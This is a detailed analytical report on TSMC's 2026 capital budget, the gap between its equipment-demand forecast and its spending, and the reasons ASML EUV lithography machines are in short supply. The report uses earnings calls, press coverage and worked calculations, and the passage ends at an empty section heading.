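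Revenue per wafer will probably contribute more than volume to TSMC's revenue growth in 2026. TSMC said in October that its capacity had historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. Shipments can grow faster than capacity for a while, as they did in 2025, if some tools were idle before. To produce TSMC's forecast revenue growth of 44%, revenue per wafer will have to rise by 24% if shipments grow by 16% again in 2026, or by 33% if they grow by 8%. Volume did contribute in the third quarter, when TSMC's inventory fell from 87 to 82 days of sales, mainly because it shipped more wafers.

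It is unclear how much of the rise in revenue per wafer comes from higher prices. Tom's Hardware listed rising wafer prices among the reasons for TSMC's growth in 2025. TSMC describes its pricing policy but doesn't give amounts. Its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, called the policy "strategic, not opportunistic" in January. In July, Wei said TSMC wouldn't suddenly multiply its prices by four or five, because its customers could not survive that. Neither statement rules out ordinary price increases.

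Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product, rose from 62.3% in the last quarter of 2025 to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026. A price increase of about 17% with no change in costs would have had the same effect, because the same costs would then be 32.3% of revenue instead of 37.7%. But TSMC attributes the improvement mainly to lower costs and fuller use of its fabs, with some help from the exchange rate early in the year. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from higher prices.

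Selling a larger share of advanced chips can lower TSMC's gross margin. N2 wafers add to revenue, but a new node is expensive to run at first, and TSMC expected N2 to reduce the margin by three to four percentage points in the second half of 2026. The margin fell to 66.4% in the third quarter, which Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes to larger shipments of N2 chips.

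## What the $60–64 billion capital budget is

TSMC's capital budget is its published forecast of capital expenditure (capex) for a calendar year, meaning spending on assets that last for several years, mainly fabs and the tools inside them. It excludes running costs such as wages, electricity, chemicals and blank wafers. The budget for 2026 is $60–64 billion. The midpoint of $62 billion is 52% more than the $40.9 billion TSMC spent in 2025 and about twice the $29.8 billion it spent in 2024.

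### Budget, payments, orders and pledges

The capex in TSMC's quarterly results is the cash it paid during the quarter, for example $13.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Orders come before most of this spending. When TSMC orders a tool for delivery the next year, most of the price usually counts toward the next year's budget, although a deposit may count toward the current year's.

TSMC's board also approved four large spending packages in 2026. The first, in February, was $44.96 billion, according to Evertiq's *TSMC board approves $45 billion for capacity expansion* (2026). TSMC (2026) announced another $31.28 billion in May, and TSMC (2026) announced $29.44 billion in August. November's $40.93 billion brought the total to about $146.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC’s 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026). This is more than twice the year's budget because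 the packages also cover later years. The November package, for example, includes the 2027 capital budget for research, according to 金融界's *台积电董事会批准约409.27亿美元资本预算 用于长期产能扩张* (2026).

The press often uses "capital budget" for both TSMC's annual spending plan and the packages its board approves. TSMC's English releases call the packages "capital appropriations," but Focus Taiwan's *TSMC approves US$29.44 billion capital budget for expansion* (2026) calls the August package a capital budget, and 金融界 does the same for the November package. A reader of the August headline could have mistaken the $29.44 billion for a new annual budget and concluded that TSMC had cut its spending plans by about half.

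TSMC's investment pledges are less firm than its annual budget. In July it added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, raising the total to $265 billion, more than four times the 2026 budget. Wei told analysts that he had no firm schedule for it and that the timing would depend on the market and customer demand. Taiwan's government has approved $44 billion of TSMC investment in the United States since December 2020, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026). That equals about 17% of the Arizona plan.

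Pledged money becomes capex only when TSMC pays for a building or a tool. In May the board also approved a capital injection of up to $20 billion into the company's Arizona subsidiary. That transfer isn't capex either, because the money stays within the group until the subsidiary spends it.

### How the 2026 budget rose

TSMC updates the budget when it reports quarterly results. The table shows each version beside the revenue forecast from the same day.

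| Date in 2026 | Capital budget for 2026 | Forecast revenue growth for 2026, in US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | $52–56 billion | Close to 30% |
| 16 April | Toward the high end of $52–56 billion | Above 30% |
| 16 July | $60–64 billion | Slightly above 40% |
| 15 October | $60–64 billion | About 44% |

TSMC's capital budget of $60–64 billion for 2026 dates from July. The company announced no new budget in September, and its 10 September release covers only revenue. The $64 billion is the most TSMC expects to spend in 2026, rather than its central estimate.

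In *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei attributed the move toward $56 billion to strong demand, especially for AI and other HPC chips. He added that TSMC was trying to bring in equipment sooner than planned. Some of the increase may therefore be spending brought forward from 2027.

Wei gave two reasons for the larger increase in July. The more important was that demand kept growing and customers were pressing for capacity. The other was inflation. "Now we buy the tools with inflation price," he told analysts. TSMC hasn't published how much each contributed. The midpoint of the budget rose by $8 billion between January and July. If everything in January's plan had become 5% more expensive, higher prices would account for $2.7 billion of that increase and extra purchases for the other $5.3 billion.

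Wei also said in July that the budget would "continue to increase," but TSMC left it unchanged in October, as Focus Taiwan reported. He may have meant later years. By mid-October, TSMC also had little time to order, receive and pay for more tools before the end of December.

TSMC's 52% increase in spending over 2025 buys a smaller increase in new capacity. In January TSMC said that the capacity to make 1,000 N2 wafers a month costs "substantially" more to build than the same capacity for N3, and that A14 will cost more still. If the average cost of new capacity rose by 25% in a year, for example, a 52% larger budget would buy only about 22% more new capacity than the year before (1.52 ÷ 1.25 ≈ 1.22).

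### What the money pays for

TSMC divides the budget by technology. The percentages were the same in January and July. The last column applies them to $62 billion, the midpoint of the budget range.

| Use | Share of the budget | US$ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced nodes | 70–80% | 43–50 |
| Specialty technologies | About 10% | About 6 |
| Advanced packaging, testing, mask making and others | 10–20% | 6–12 |

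Specialty technologies are manufacturing processes that TSMC adapts to a particular kind of chip, often on older nodes. The company is adding capacity in Japan for image sensors and in Germany for chips used in cars and industry. Wei said in July that power management chips, which AI data centers need in large numbers, were among the few older-node products in short supply.

Since specialty technologies take a nearly fixed share, any extra money for packaging and testing has to come from advanced nodes. A Goldman Sachs analyst asked in July why TSMC doesn't give packaging its own figure. Wei answered that the company shifts money to whichever tools are limiting production, sometimes in wafer processing and sometimes in packaging. He said it had recently needed more testers, the machines that check finished chips. The published ranges are wide enough for TSMC to move about $6 billion between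 advanced nodes and the packaging and testing category without revising them.

Packaging has nevertheless become a larger part of the business. Huang said in January that its share of capex used to be 10% or less. Advanced packaging brought in about 8% of TSMC's revenue in 2024 and slightly over 10% in 2025, and the company expected a low-teens percentage in 2026.

The published split combines tools and buildings, so it doesn't show how much of the $60–64 billion goes to equipment suppliers. One indication is November's board package, which sets aside $19.44 billion, or about 48% of the package, for advanced-node tools, according to EconoTimes. The rest includes packaging and specialty capacity, construction and leased assets. One package may not be typical, but the equipment forecast that nearly doubled covers only part of TSMC's capex.

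### What TSMC has to spend in the fourth quarter

TSMC spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. To stay within its budget, it has to spend between $19.4 billion and $23.4 billion in the last three. The third-quarter figures come from 张, and the earlier ones from TSMC's calls. The last row converts the required amount at TSMC's assumed exchange rate of NT$31.8 to the US dollar.

| Quarter | Capex, US$ billion | Capex, NT$ billion | Cash from operations, NT$ billion |
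|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 11.5 | 357 | 726 |
| January–March 2026 | 11.1 | 351 | 699 |
| April–June 2026 | 15.7 | 496 | 783 |
| July–September 2026 | 13.8 | 443 | 920 |
| October–December 2026, required | 19.4–23.4 | 617–744 | |

To meet its budget, TSMC would have to spend far more in the fourth quarter than in any earlier quarter of the year. Reaching the bottom of the range would take 41% more than it spent in the third quarter, and reaching the top would take 70% more. If TSMC only matched its second-quarter spending of $15.7 billion, its capex for the year would be $56.3 billion, barely above the range it announced in January, so nearly all of July's increase depends on the fourth quarter.

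TSMC's capex has made a similar jump before, rising about 75% from $6.4 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $11.2 billion in the fourth. When TSMC confirmed the 2026 budget in mid-October, it already knew its third-quarter spending and had a good idea of which tools would arrive by December. Spending will probably reach the $60–64 billion range, more likely the lower half than the top.

TSMC is unlikely to underspend its budget for lack of money. Its operations brought in NT$2,402 billion in cash in the first nine months, almost twice the NT$1,290 billion it spent on capex. At the end of September it held cash and securities worth $126 billion, about twice the whole year's budget. Late tools or unfinished buildings are more likely to cause a shortfall. Some of the delayed spending would then move into 2027, making that year's capex look higher without any change in TSMC's plans.

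### Capital intensity since 2021

Capital intensity is capex divided by revenue in the same period, or the share of each dollar of sales that a company puts into long-lived assets. The 2026 revenue in the table is based on the 44% growth that TSMC forecast in October. The figures for 2021–2023 are from TSMC's results for those years.

| Year | Capex, US$ billion | Revenue, US$ billion | Capital intensity |
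|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 30.0 | 56.8 | 53% |
| 2022 | 36.3 | 75.9 | 48% |
| 2023 | 30.4 | 69.3 | 44% |
| 2024 | 29.8 | 90.1 | 33% |
| 2025 | 40.9 | 122.4 | 33% |
| 2026 | 60–64 | About 176 | 34–36% |

By this measure the record budget is not unusually large. TSMC will spend about twice as many dollars as in 2021, but a much smaller share of its revenue. Its spending hardly changed between 2021 and 2024, while revenue grew by almost 60%.

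In April an analyst from UBS asked whether capex would now grow faster than revenue. Huang answered that revenue had grown faster in the past few years, that this should continue if TSMC did its job right, and that he expected no "sudden surge in capital intensity." Revenue did grow faster over the period since 2021 as a whole, but capex grew slightly faster in 2025 (37% against 36%). In 2026 capex will grow by at least 47% if TSMC stays within its budget, compared with about 44% for revenue. The resulting rise in capital intensity is small, which is consistent with Huang's forecast of no surge.

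Capital intensity is less informative when spending takes years to increase output. Wei said in January that the year's capex would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, so the 2026 ratio compares spending on future capacity with sales from capacity built earlier. The ratio can also rise without any extra spending. If TSMC kept its capex at $62 billion but its revenue fell back to the 2025 level, the ratio would rise to 51%, close to its 2021 level.

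### How the spending affects gross margin

TSMC spreads the price of a tool over the years it expects to use it, rather than subtracting the full amount from profit in the year it pays. This annual charge, called depreciation, begins when the tool is ready for use. A Bank of America analyst pointed out in April that N3 production began in late 2022 and that TSMC would have fully depreciated some of the equipment by 2027, which implies a period of about five years. At that rate, a $100 million tool would add $20 million a year to TSMC's costs for five years.

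Because of this delay, costs rise more slowly than spending at first. TSMC expected its depreciation to grow by a high-teens percentage in 2026, while its capex grows by about half. Much of the depreciation on the tools it buys in 2026 will come in 2027 and later.

Depreciation also stays the same however many wafers a fab makes. If a fab has $1 billion of depreciation a year and makes 100,000 wafers, depreciation is $10,000 per wafer. If orders fall and it makes only 70,000, that rises to about $14,300. Gross margin therefore rises when fabs are full and drops quickly when they aren't.

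TSMC says its gross margin fell from 67.7% to 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026 mainly because of N2, its new node. It had expected N2 to lower the margin by three to four percentage points, which would be $1.4–1.9 billion of gross profit in that quarter. It expects a margin of 65–67% in the fourth quarter.

Fabs outside Taiwan also lower the margin, because they cost more to run. In October, according to 张, TSMC estimated this effect at close to two percentage points for 2026, down from an earlier forecast of two to three. Without either effect, the third-quarter margin would have been about 71–72%. Outsiders can't check these estimates, because TSMC doesn't publish its costs by node or country.

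The effect of N2 should fade as production grows and the tools age. N3 followed the same course, and TSMC expected N3's gross margin to reach the company average in the second half of 2026, almost four years after production began. Huang said in April that margins on nodes with fully depreciated tools are generally very high. The overseas effect will probably grow, and TSMC expects it to reach three to four percentage points in the next few years as more American fabs start up.

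If TSMC spent all $62 billion on tools with a five-year life, they would add $12.4 billion a year in depreciation, or 7% of its 2026 revenue. With no additional sales, gross margin would fall from about 66% to 59%, still above the 56% that TSMC considers achievable over the long term. If it spent the same amount again in 2027 and still sold no more, the margin would fall to about 52%. Both estimates overstate costs, because buildings last longer than five years and older tools stop adding depreciation. But they show that TSMC could bear one year of overspending, though not several years without growth.

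### Spending from 2026 to 2028

TSMC has published no budget for 2027 or 2028. It did announce a multi-year plan in 2021, to spend $100 billion over three years, and it spent about $97 billion from 2021 to 2023.

Analysts asked for a similar number in January, April and July 2026, and Huang declined each time, instead comparing the next three years with the past three. TSMC spent $101 billion from 2023 to 2025, and in January he expected the next three-year total to be "significantly higher." In July he said it would be "even more significantly higher." The October guidance was that capital spending from 2026 to 2028 will be significantly higher than in the past three years, as AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* also reports.

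This commits TSMC to less than it seems to, because spending in 2026 alone will equal about 60% of the earlier total. If TSMC spends $62 billion in 2026, it needs only $39 billion more over the next two years to reach $101 billion. It could cut its annual spending by two-thirds after 2026 and still slightly exceed the earlier total. A "significantly higher" total rules out a cut that deep but still allows a large one.

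The board's approvals are better evidence that spending will stay high. Even if all of TSMC's 2026 capital spending came from the $146.6 billion approved that year, at least $82 billion would remain for later years. If some of it came from earlier approvals, more would remain. TSMC could still delay or cancel projects, and it may spend part of the money after 2028 because the approvals have no public deadline.

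Keeping capex at $62 billion a year would bring the three-year total to $186 billion, 84% more than in the previous three years. In January a Goldman Sachs analyst suggested a total of $200 billion, which Huang neither confirmed nor rejected. To reach it, TSMC would have to average $69 billion a year in 2027 and 2028, 11% above the 2026 midpoint. That is less than outside analysts expect for 2027.

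## What nearly doubled: the forecast of equipment needed

Between January and July 2026, the midpoint of TSMC's capital budget rose by about 15%, but its forecast of the equipment it needed rose much faster. Cliff Hou said on 2 September at Semicon Taiwan, a chip industry trade show in Taipei, that the forecast had risen from a base of 1 at the end of 2025 to 1.5 a quarter later and 1.9 in July (林, 2026, *AI需求增速30年未見！台積電設備需求半年暴增90％*).

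### Hou's statement and how the press reported it

Hou gave the figures in a panel discussion to illustrate how fast demand was growing. He also chairs Taiwan's semiconductor industry association, and he used the occasion to urge the whole supply chain to expand faster, according to Newtalk's *台積電：AI需求成長迅猛是30年未見 全球20座廠同時推進* (2026), which carries the Central News Agency's account. He had a reason to stress how strong demand was, because TSMC will get its tools sooner if suppliers believe the orders are coming. A toolmaker could discount TSMC's forecast, just as Wei discounts the forecasts of TSMC's own customers.

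Reports disagree about the middle figure. 박 (2026) puts it at 1.25 in *TSMC "AI 수요 30년간 처음"…반도체 장비 수요 1.9배로*, citing Bloomberg and Taiwanese media in general. The figure of 1.5 is more likely to be right because it appears in both 林's report for the Liberty Times and the Central News Agency's account, and both outlets photographed Hou at the event.

The middle figure determines whether the increases in the forecast seem to be getting smaller or larger. With 1.5, the forecast rose by 50% in the first quarter and by another 27% by July. With 1.25, it rose by 25% and then by 52%.

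Some accounts also get the speaker's name, title or identity wrong. Hou is a senior vice president and deputy co-chief operating officer, but TrendForce's *TSMC Equipment Demand Reportedly Jumps 90% in Just Over Half a Year* (2026) omits "deputy," and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026) calls him Jeffrey. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Expansion Fails to Meet AI Demand* (2026) is the most misleading, as it credits the statement to "Co-COO, C.C. Wei." Wei is the chief executive and was not on the panel.

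### What the figure of 1.9 counts

The forecast covers purchases in 2026. Newtalk describes it as how much equipment TSMC needs to buy "this year" to satisfy its customers. 东方财富网's *台积电：同时盖20座晶圆厂也不够应付AI需求* (2026) says TSMC made the original estimate at the end of 2025, when it assessed customer demand for 2026. Neither report says when the tools will arrive, and a tool TSMC buys in 2026 could arrive in 2027.

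Caixin's *Business Brief (Sept. 3)* (2026) and 박 refer instead to "quarterly" purchases. The word may only mean that TSMC updates its forecast every quarter. If it means purchases in a single quarter, the increase for the whole year is smaller. Suppose TSMC had planned equal purchases in all four quarters, then bought the planned amount in the first, 1.5 times that amount in the second and 1.9 times in each of the last two. Its purchases for the year would be 58% above plan, still far more than 15%.

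It is also unclear whether the forecast counts tools or money. The Chinese phrase in Newtalk's report, 多少設備, can mean either "how many machines" or "how much equipment." Hou's original words might settle the question. He seems to have spoken English, since TaiwanPlus' *MediaTek CEO Calls for a ‘Global Taiwan Supply Chain’* quotes him in English from the same event, but those quotations are about fabs and demand, not the equipment figures. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* treats the forecast as a number of tools.

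Taipei Times (2026) gives a third account, reporting that TSMC had raised its total capital spending by about 90% from its estimate at the end of 2025. This can't be right, because a 90% increase on January's midpoint of $54 billion would have produced a budget of about $103 billion, not $60–64 billion. The reporter may have confused the equipment forecast with the budget, which TSMC also revised in April and July.

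Under any of these readings, 1.9 is the ratio of one forecast to another. It doesn't mean TSMC needs 1.9 times as much equipment as it bought in 2025. The January budget was already 32% above 2025 spending. If planned equipment purchases had grown at the same rate, July's requirement would be about 2.5 times the 2025 purchases (1.32 × 1.9 ≈ 2.5).

A small change in expected demand can greatly change a foundry's equipment needs, because a foundry buys most new tools to cover the gap between its present capacity and the capacity it expects to need. Suppose a foundry can process 100,000 wafers a month and expects to need capacity for 110,000 in two years. It has to buy tools for 10,000. If it raises its forecast to 119,000, it needs tools for 19,000, or 90% more, although expected demand has risen by only 8%. If it went back to expecting 110,000, its equipment needs would fall by almost half.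 The figure therefore doesn't mean that demand for AI chips nearly doubled in six months, although Newtalk's opening sentence gives that impression.

Hou described the equipment TSMC would have to buy to meet demand, but TSMC may not have ordered all of it. The company hasn't published the number, types, value or delivery dates of the tools in the forecast, so outsiders can't convert the 1.9 figure into dollars or wafers without making assumptions.

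### Why the budget rose by only 15%

Tom's Hardware pointed out that TSMC's budget had grown "nowhere near 90%." The midpoint of the budget range rose 14.8%, from $54 billion in January to $62 billion in July. Even from the bottom of the January range ($52 billion) to the top of the July range ($64 billion), the increase is 23%.

#### Spending on buildings

The budget covers buildings as well as equipment, so a 90% increase in equipment spending would raise the total by less than 90%. The exact increase depends on equipment's share of the budget, which TSMC doesn't publish. The table shows the effect for three possible shares of the January midpoint, assuming all other spending stayed the same.

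| Equipment's share of the $54 billion | Equipment spending in January plan, US$ billion | Total budget if equipment spending rose 90%, US$ billion | Rise in equipment spending that gives a $62 billion budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 9 | 62 | 90% |
| 50% | 27 | 78 | 30% |
| 70% | 38 | 88 | 21% |

Buildings could explain the whole gap only if equipment made up about 16% of the budget, but its share is much higher. Tools for advanced nodes alone made up about 48% of the spending package that TSMC's board approved in November, and DIGITIMES's *TSMC's swelling facilities budget signals a global capacity race* notes that machines are usually a chipmaker's largest expense. Its title also suggests that TSMC's spending on buildings is rising, which would leave less of the extra $8 billion for tools. Equipment payments in 2026 have therefore probably risen by at most 30% since the January plan.

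#### Cheaper tools

If the forecast counts machines, TSMC could need 90% more of them without spending 90% more, provided the additional ones are cheaper. If equipment made up half the January budget, TSMC would have to buy 90% more machines with 30% more money, so the additional machines would have to cost, on average, a third as much as those in the original plan. If equipment made up 70% of the budget, they would have to cost less than a quarter as much.

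Some of the additional tools, such as testers, are probably cheaper than average, since an EUV machine costs far more than most other tools. But a new N2 fab needs expensive machines too, and tool prices have risen. A shift toward cheaper tools may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

#### Payment in later years

Capital spending covers payments rather than orders, so a tool that TSMC orders in July 2026 for delivery in mid-2027 can raise the 2026 equipment forecast while adding little to the 2026 budget.

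The timing of the revisions fits this explanation. The forecast had already reached 1.5 by the end of the first quarter, but in April TSMC only moved its spending guidance toward the top of the January range, which is at most 4% above the midpoint. The board's approvals also fit, since they exceed the 2026 budget by more than $80 billion.

At the September panel, MediaTek chief executive Rick Tsai said his company had asked TSMC and the packaging company ASE for more capacity from 2027 to 2029, the Taipei Times reports. TSMC would not need some of the tools for that capacity until after 2026.

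In April, TSMC described an effort to bring in equipment early, which has the opposite effect because it moves payments into 2026. The budget did rise, so this probably happened to some extent.

#### Limits on what suppliers can deliver

TSMC may also need more equipment in 2026 than its suppliers can build. In early June, Wei named equipment as one of the bottlenecks (Chen, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers*). Late deliveries would push payments into 2027.

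The size of the equipment market makes some shortfall likely. SEMI (2026), the equipment industry's trade association, expects worldwide spending on equipment for 300 mm fabs to exceed $150 billion for the first time in 2027, so the 2026 total should be lower. If equipment made up 50 to 70% of TSMC's January budget, a 90% increase would require another $24–34 billion of tools, or at least 16 to 23% of worldwide spending on 300 mm fab equipment in 2026. This comparison is rough because TSMC's forecast may include packaging and testing tools that SEMI's figure leaves out. Even so, suppliers could hardly have added that much output for one customer within a few months.

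Late payment and limited supply are hard to tell apart from outside the company, because both move spending from 2026 into later years. If TSMC chose later delivery dates because its new buildings weren't ready, the tools are arriving when it can use them. If suppliers set the dates, TSMC may have finished cleanrooms without machines to put in them. Both are probably happening, at different fabs. Late payment and limited supply together are the most likely reason for most of the gap, with buildings and cheaper tools explaining the rest.

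### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how orders could rise by 90% while the year's spending rises by 15%. The budget totals are close to TSMC's published midpoints, but everything else rests on these assumptions:

- TSMC orders everything in its equipment forecast, and the forecast measures money.
- The December forecast was for $30 billion of new tool orders in 2026.
- TSMC pays 30% of the value of those orders in 2026, and the rest later.
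- It also pays $18 billion in 2026 for tools it ordered in earlier years.
- Buildings and all other spending cost $27 billion in both plans.

| | Original plan, US$ billion | July plan, US$ billion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool orders in 2026 | 30.0 | 57.0 | +90% |
| Paid in 2026 for those orders | 9.0 | 17.1 | +90% |
| Paid in 2026 for earlier orders | 18.0 | 18.0 | 0% |
| Buildings and other spending | 27.0 | 27.0 | 0% |
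| **Total capex in 2026** | **54.0** | **62.1** | **+15%** |
| Left to pay after 2026 | 21.0 | 39.9 | +90% |

New orders nearly double, but only the part TSMC pays for in 2026 affects that year's budget. The other two kinds of spending don't change, so the total budget rises by an even smaller percentage.

The result depends heavily on the 30% assumption. If TSMC paid for half of the additional orders in 2026, the budget would rise to $67.5 billion, above the top of its range. If it paid for only 20%, the budget would rise to $59.4 billion, leaving $2.6 billion of the actual increase for higher prices and more construction. A low percentage is plausible because TSMC added these orders during the year, so suppliers had less time to deliver them.

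The explanation can be tested against TSMC's 2027 budget, which the company will probably announce in January 2027, since it announced its 2026 budget in January. In the example, if TSMC paid the remaining $39.9 billion in 2027 and its other spending stayed at $27 billion, its capex that year would be about $76 billion even if new orders fell back to $30 billion. If it ordered another $57 billion of tools, capex would be about $84 billion. A budget close to $62 billion would suggest that TSMC had not ordered much of the equipment in Hou's forecast, or that suppliers would deliver much of it only in 2028 or later.

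## Why chipmaking equipment is scarce

On 14 October 2026, ASML, the only maker of EUV lithography machines, said that its planned supply of machines for 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers," according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). The next day, TSMC told analysts that equipment was in tight supply.

### Shortages, lead times and prices

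A tool is in shortage when buyers willing to pay the going price can't get it delivered when they want it. A long lead time alone doesn't prove a shortage, because complex machines take many months to build even for the first customer in line, and a chipmaker that knows this can order early and receive its tool when its fab is ready. A high price doesn't prove a shortage either, as long as everyone willing to pay it gets a machine on time.

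StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of ASML's July earnings call, quotes chief executive Christophe Fouquet as saying that higher output had let the company meet customers' requests for additional EUV machines in 2026. Fouquet said ASML also had the capacity to meet demand in 2027, though demand was still changing. But ASML had already sold nearly all the standard EUV machines it planned to build in 2027, so a chipmaker that placed a new order in July would probably have had to wait about a year and a half, until 2028.

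By October, ASML expected to leave some demand for 2027 and 2028 unmet, which counts as a shortage. The EUV shortage is therefore mostly a forecast about later deliveries, and it doesn't explain why TSMC might have lacked a machine in the summer of 2026.

### The main kinds of tools

| Tool | What it does | Main makers |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Projects the chip pattern onto the wafer | ASML; Nikon and Canon for older types |
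| Coating and developing | Applies the light-sensitive resist and washes part of it away | Tokyo Electron |
| Deposition | Adds thin films | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, ASM International |
| Etching | Cuts the pattern into the film | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials |
| Cleaning | Removes particles and chemical residue | Screen, Tokyo Electron |
| Polishing | Flattens the surface before the next layer | Applied Materials, Ebara |
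| Inspection and measurement | Finds defects and checks dimensions | KLA, Applied Materials, Hitachi High-Tech, ASML |
| Testing | Checks that finished chips work | Advantest, Teradyne |

Chipmakers can buy every type of tool except EUV lithography machines from more than one supplier, but switching suppliers is slow because engineers tune each step of a process to a particular machine.

A shortage of one kind of tool limits a fab's whole output. If a fab has *n* tools of one kind, each tool can process *r* wafers a month, and every wafer needs that step *k* times, those tools can support *n* × *r* / *k* finished wafers a month. The fab's capacity is the lowest of these figures across all its kinds of tools.

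An EUV machine that exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time makes about 115,000 exposures a month. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, one machine can process about 5,800 wafers a month, and six can process about 34,600. A fab with six EUV machines but only enough etching machines for 28,000 wafers a month will make 28,000, and its EUV machines will be idle for about a fifth of the time they could run. A missing etcher or tester can therefore limit a fab's output just as a missing EUV machine can, even though the EUV machine costs many times more.

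ASML's warning covers only lithography. The evidence for a wider shortage comes mainly from TSMC, which said in July that it needed more testers and in October spoke of equipment in general.

### How an EUV machine works

The smallest feature a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

*k* × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor *k* depends on the process, and the table assumes a value of 0.3.

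| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
| Low-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm |

Immersion machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and a film of water between the lens and the wafer. They can produce finer patterns by splitting one layer into several exposures, but each extra exposure adds time and steps. An advanced fab uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines for its finest layers and immersion machines for many others, so it needs both. Low-NA EUV is the current standard.

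Intel already uses High-NA machines for some of its processors. TSMC plans to start using them in 2030, when Wei expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for mass production, according to 张. Until then, TSMC depends on low-NA machines for all its EUV layers.

EUV light is hard to produce. Inside the machine, a laser from the German company Trumpf hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. A first pulse flattens each droplet, and a second turns it into a plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass also absorb EUV, so the light has to travel through a vacuum, and ASML has to use mirrors instead of lenses.

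The mirrors come from Zeiss SMT, the chip equipment division of the German optics company Zeiss. Each one reflects at most about 70% of the light, so only about 3% is left after ten reflections (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). If each mirror reflected 65%, only 1.3% would be left, and each exposure would take more than twice as long. Small flaws in the mirrors can therefore greatly reduce a chipmaker's output, which is one reason Zeiss can't just polish them faster.

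ASML assembles and tests the machines in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, then ships them in sections and reassembles them in the customer's fab. It has secured some of its most important suppliers by buying all or part of them. It owns Cymer, which developed the light source, and about a quarter of Zeiss SMT.

### The dependence on Zeiss

ASML's annual report for 2025 lists Zeiss SMT's capacity as a limit on ASML's output, according to *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (James, 2026). Zeiss is slowly expanding its main site in Oberkochen. It broke ground in May 2022 and moved into the first new building, which contains offices, in July 2026, according to *Zeiss SMT expands capacity in Oberkochen and key semiconductor markets* (Evertiq, 2026). The whole project will add about 25,000 square meters for production and related work.

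Frank Rohmund, who runs the division, is more optimistic. He told Bloomberg in early August that Zeiss was confident it could meet the strong demand for its products (Nieuws.nl, *Zeiss kan vraag aan*, 2026). At the time, ASML also thought its plans matched demand. Rohmund may have been right about the orders Zeiss had then, but ASML has since begun to look for more output in 2028.

ASML sold few immersion machines in the first half of 2026 because in 2025 it had told Zeiss to prepare optics for far fewer than customers turned out to want, chief financial officer Roger Dassen said in July. ASML expected to catch up in the second half, but only to about 130 immersion machines for the year, roughly the same as in 2025.

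### ASML's output and expansion plans

ASML sold 113 new lithography systems in the third quarter of 2026, after 86 in the second and 67 in the first. These totals include all types of lithography machine, and most are not EUV. ASML expects to ship about 65 low-NA EUV machines in 2026, compared with 48 EUV machines in 2025.

ASML's quarterly sales rose by 25% to €11.7 billion, including €3.3 billion from servicing and upgrading customers' existing machines. The €3.3 billion was more than ASML had forecast, because chipmakers were buying upgrades that let their machines process more wafers. Upgrades need no new cleanroom space, which makes them attractive to chipmakers that can't get enough new machines, but upgrades can't replace all the new machines these companies need.

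ASML (2026) published its expansion plans in July. The table's 2027 and 2028 figures for immersion machines are calculated by applying ASML's planned 30% increases to the 2026 number.

| Machine | 2026 | 2027, planned | 2028, under study in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-NA EUV | About 65 | About 85 | About 110 |
| Immersion | About 130 | About 170 | About 220 |

New EUV capacity will grow faster than the number of machines shipped because ASML is replacing an older model with faster ones. Dassen said that the EUV machines ASML ships in 2027 will add about 45% more wafer capacity than those it ships in 2026. The average machine shipped in 2027 will therefore process about 12% more wafers than the average one shipped in 2026 (1.45 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 1.12).

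ASML can make both 30% increases in its existing cleanrooms. In October it said it was looking for ways to go beyond the second. "So we have to do more," Fouquet said, "especially in 2028 and beyond" (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026). ASML announced no further increase for 2027, so chipmakers will probably remain short of machines that year unless their demand falls or upgrades fill the gap.

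ASML also began building a second large campus, in Eindhoven, on 8 September. If construction takes as long as it did at Zeiss, the campus will add little capacity before 2030. Even if ASML builds faster, the campus is unlikely to relieve the shortage the company expects in 2027.

### Why higher prices don't end the shortage

ASML took in €11.6 billion from 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. That is about €240 million each. In principle, ASML could raise the price until customers want only as many machines as it can build.

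A moderate price increase would hardly reduce TSMC's demand. In the earlier example, one EUV machine was enough for about 5,800 wafers a month. At TSMC's average revenue per wafer in 2025, about $8,150, that comes to more than $560 million of sales a year, and wafers that need EUV sell for more than the average. If ASML raised its price by 10%, the extra €24 million would equal less than three weeks of those sales, so a chipmaker with customers waiting would pay it.

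ASML signaled in July that it had room to raise prices, and it reportedly plans increases across its equipment despite resistance from TSMC, its largest customer (Hsiao, 2026, *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint*). But Dassen said new prices take time to affect sales because customers order far ahead. In the meantime, much of ASML's production will be machines ordered at old prices.

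### Memory makers and other buyers

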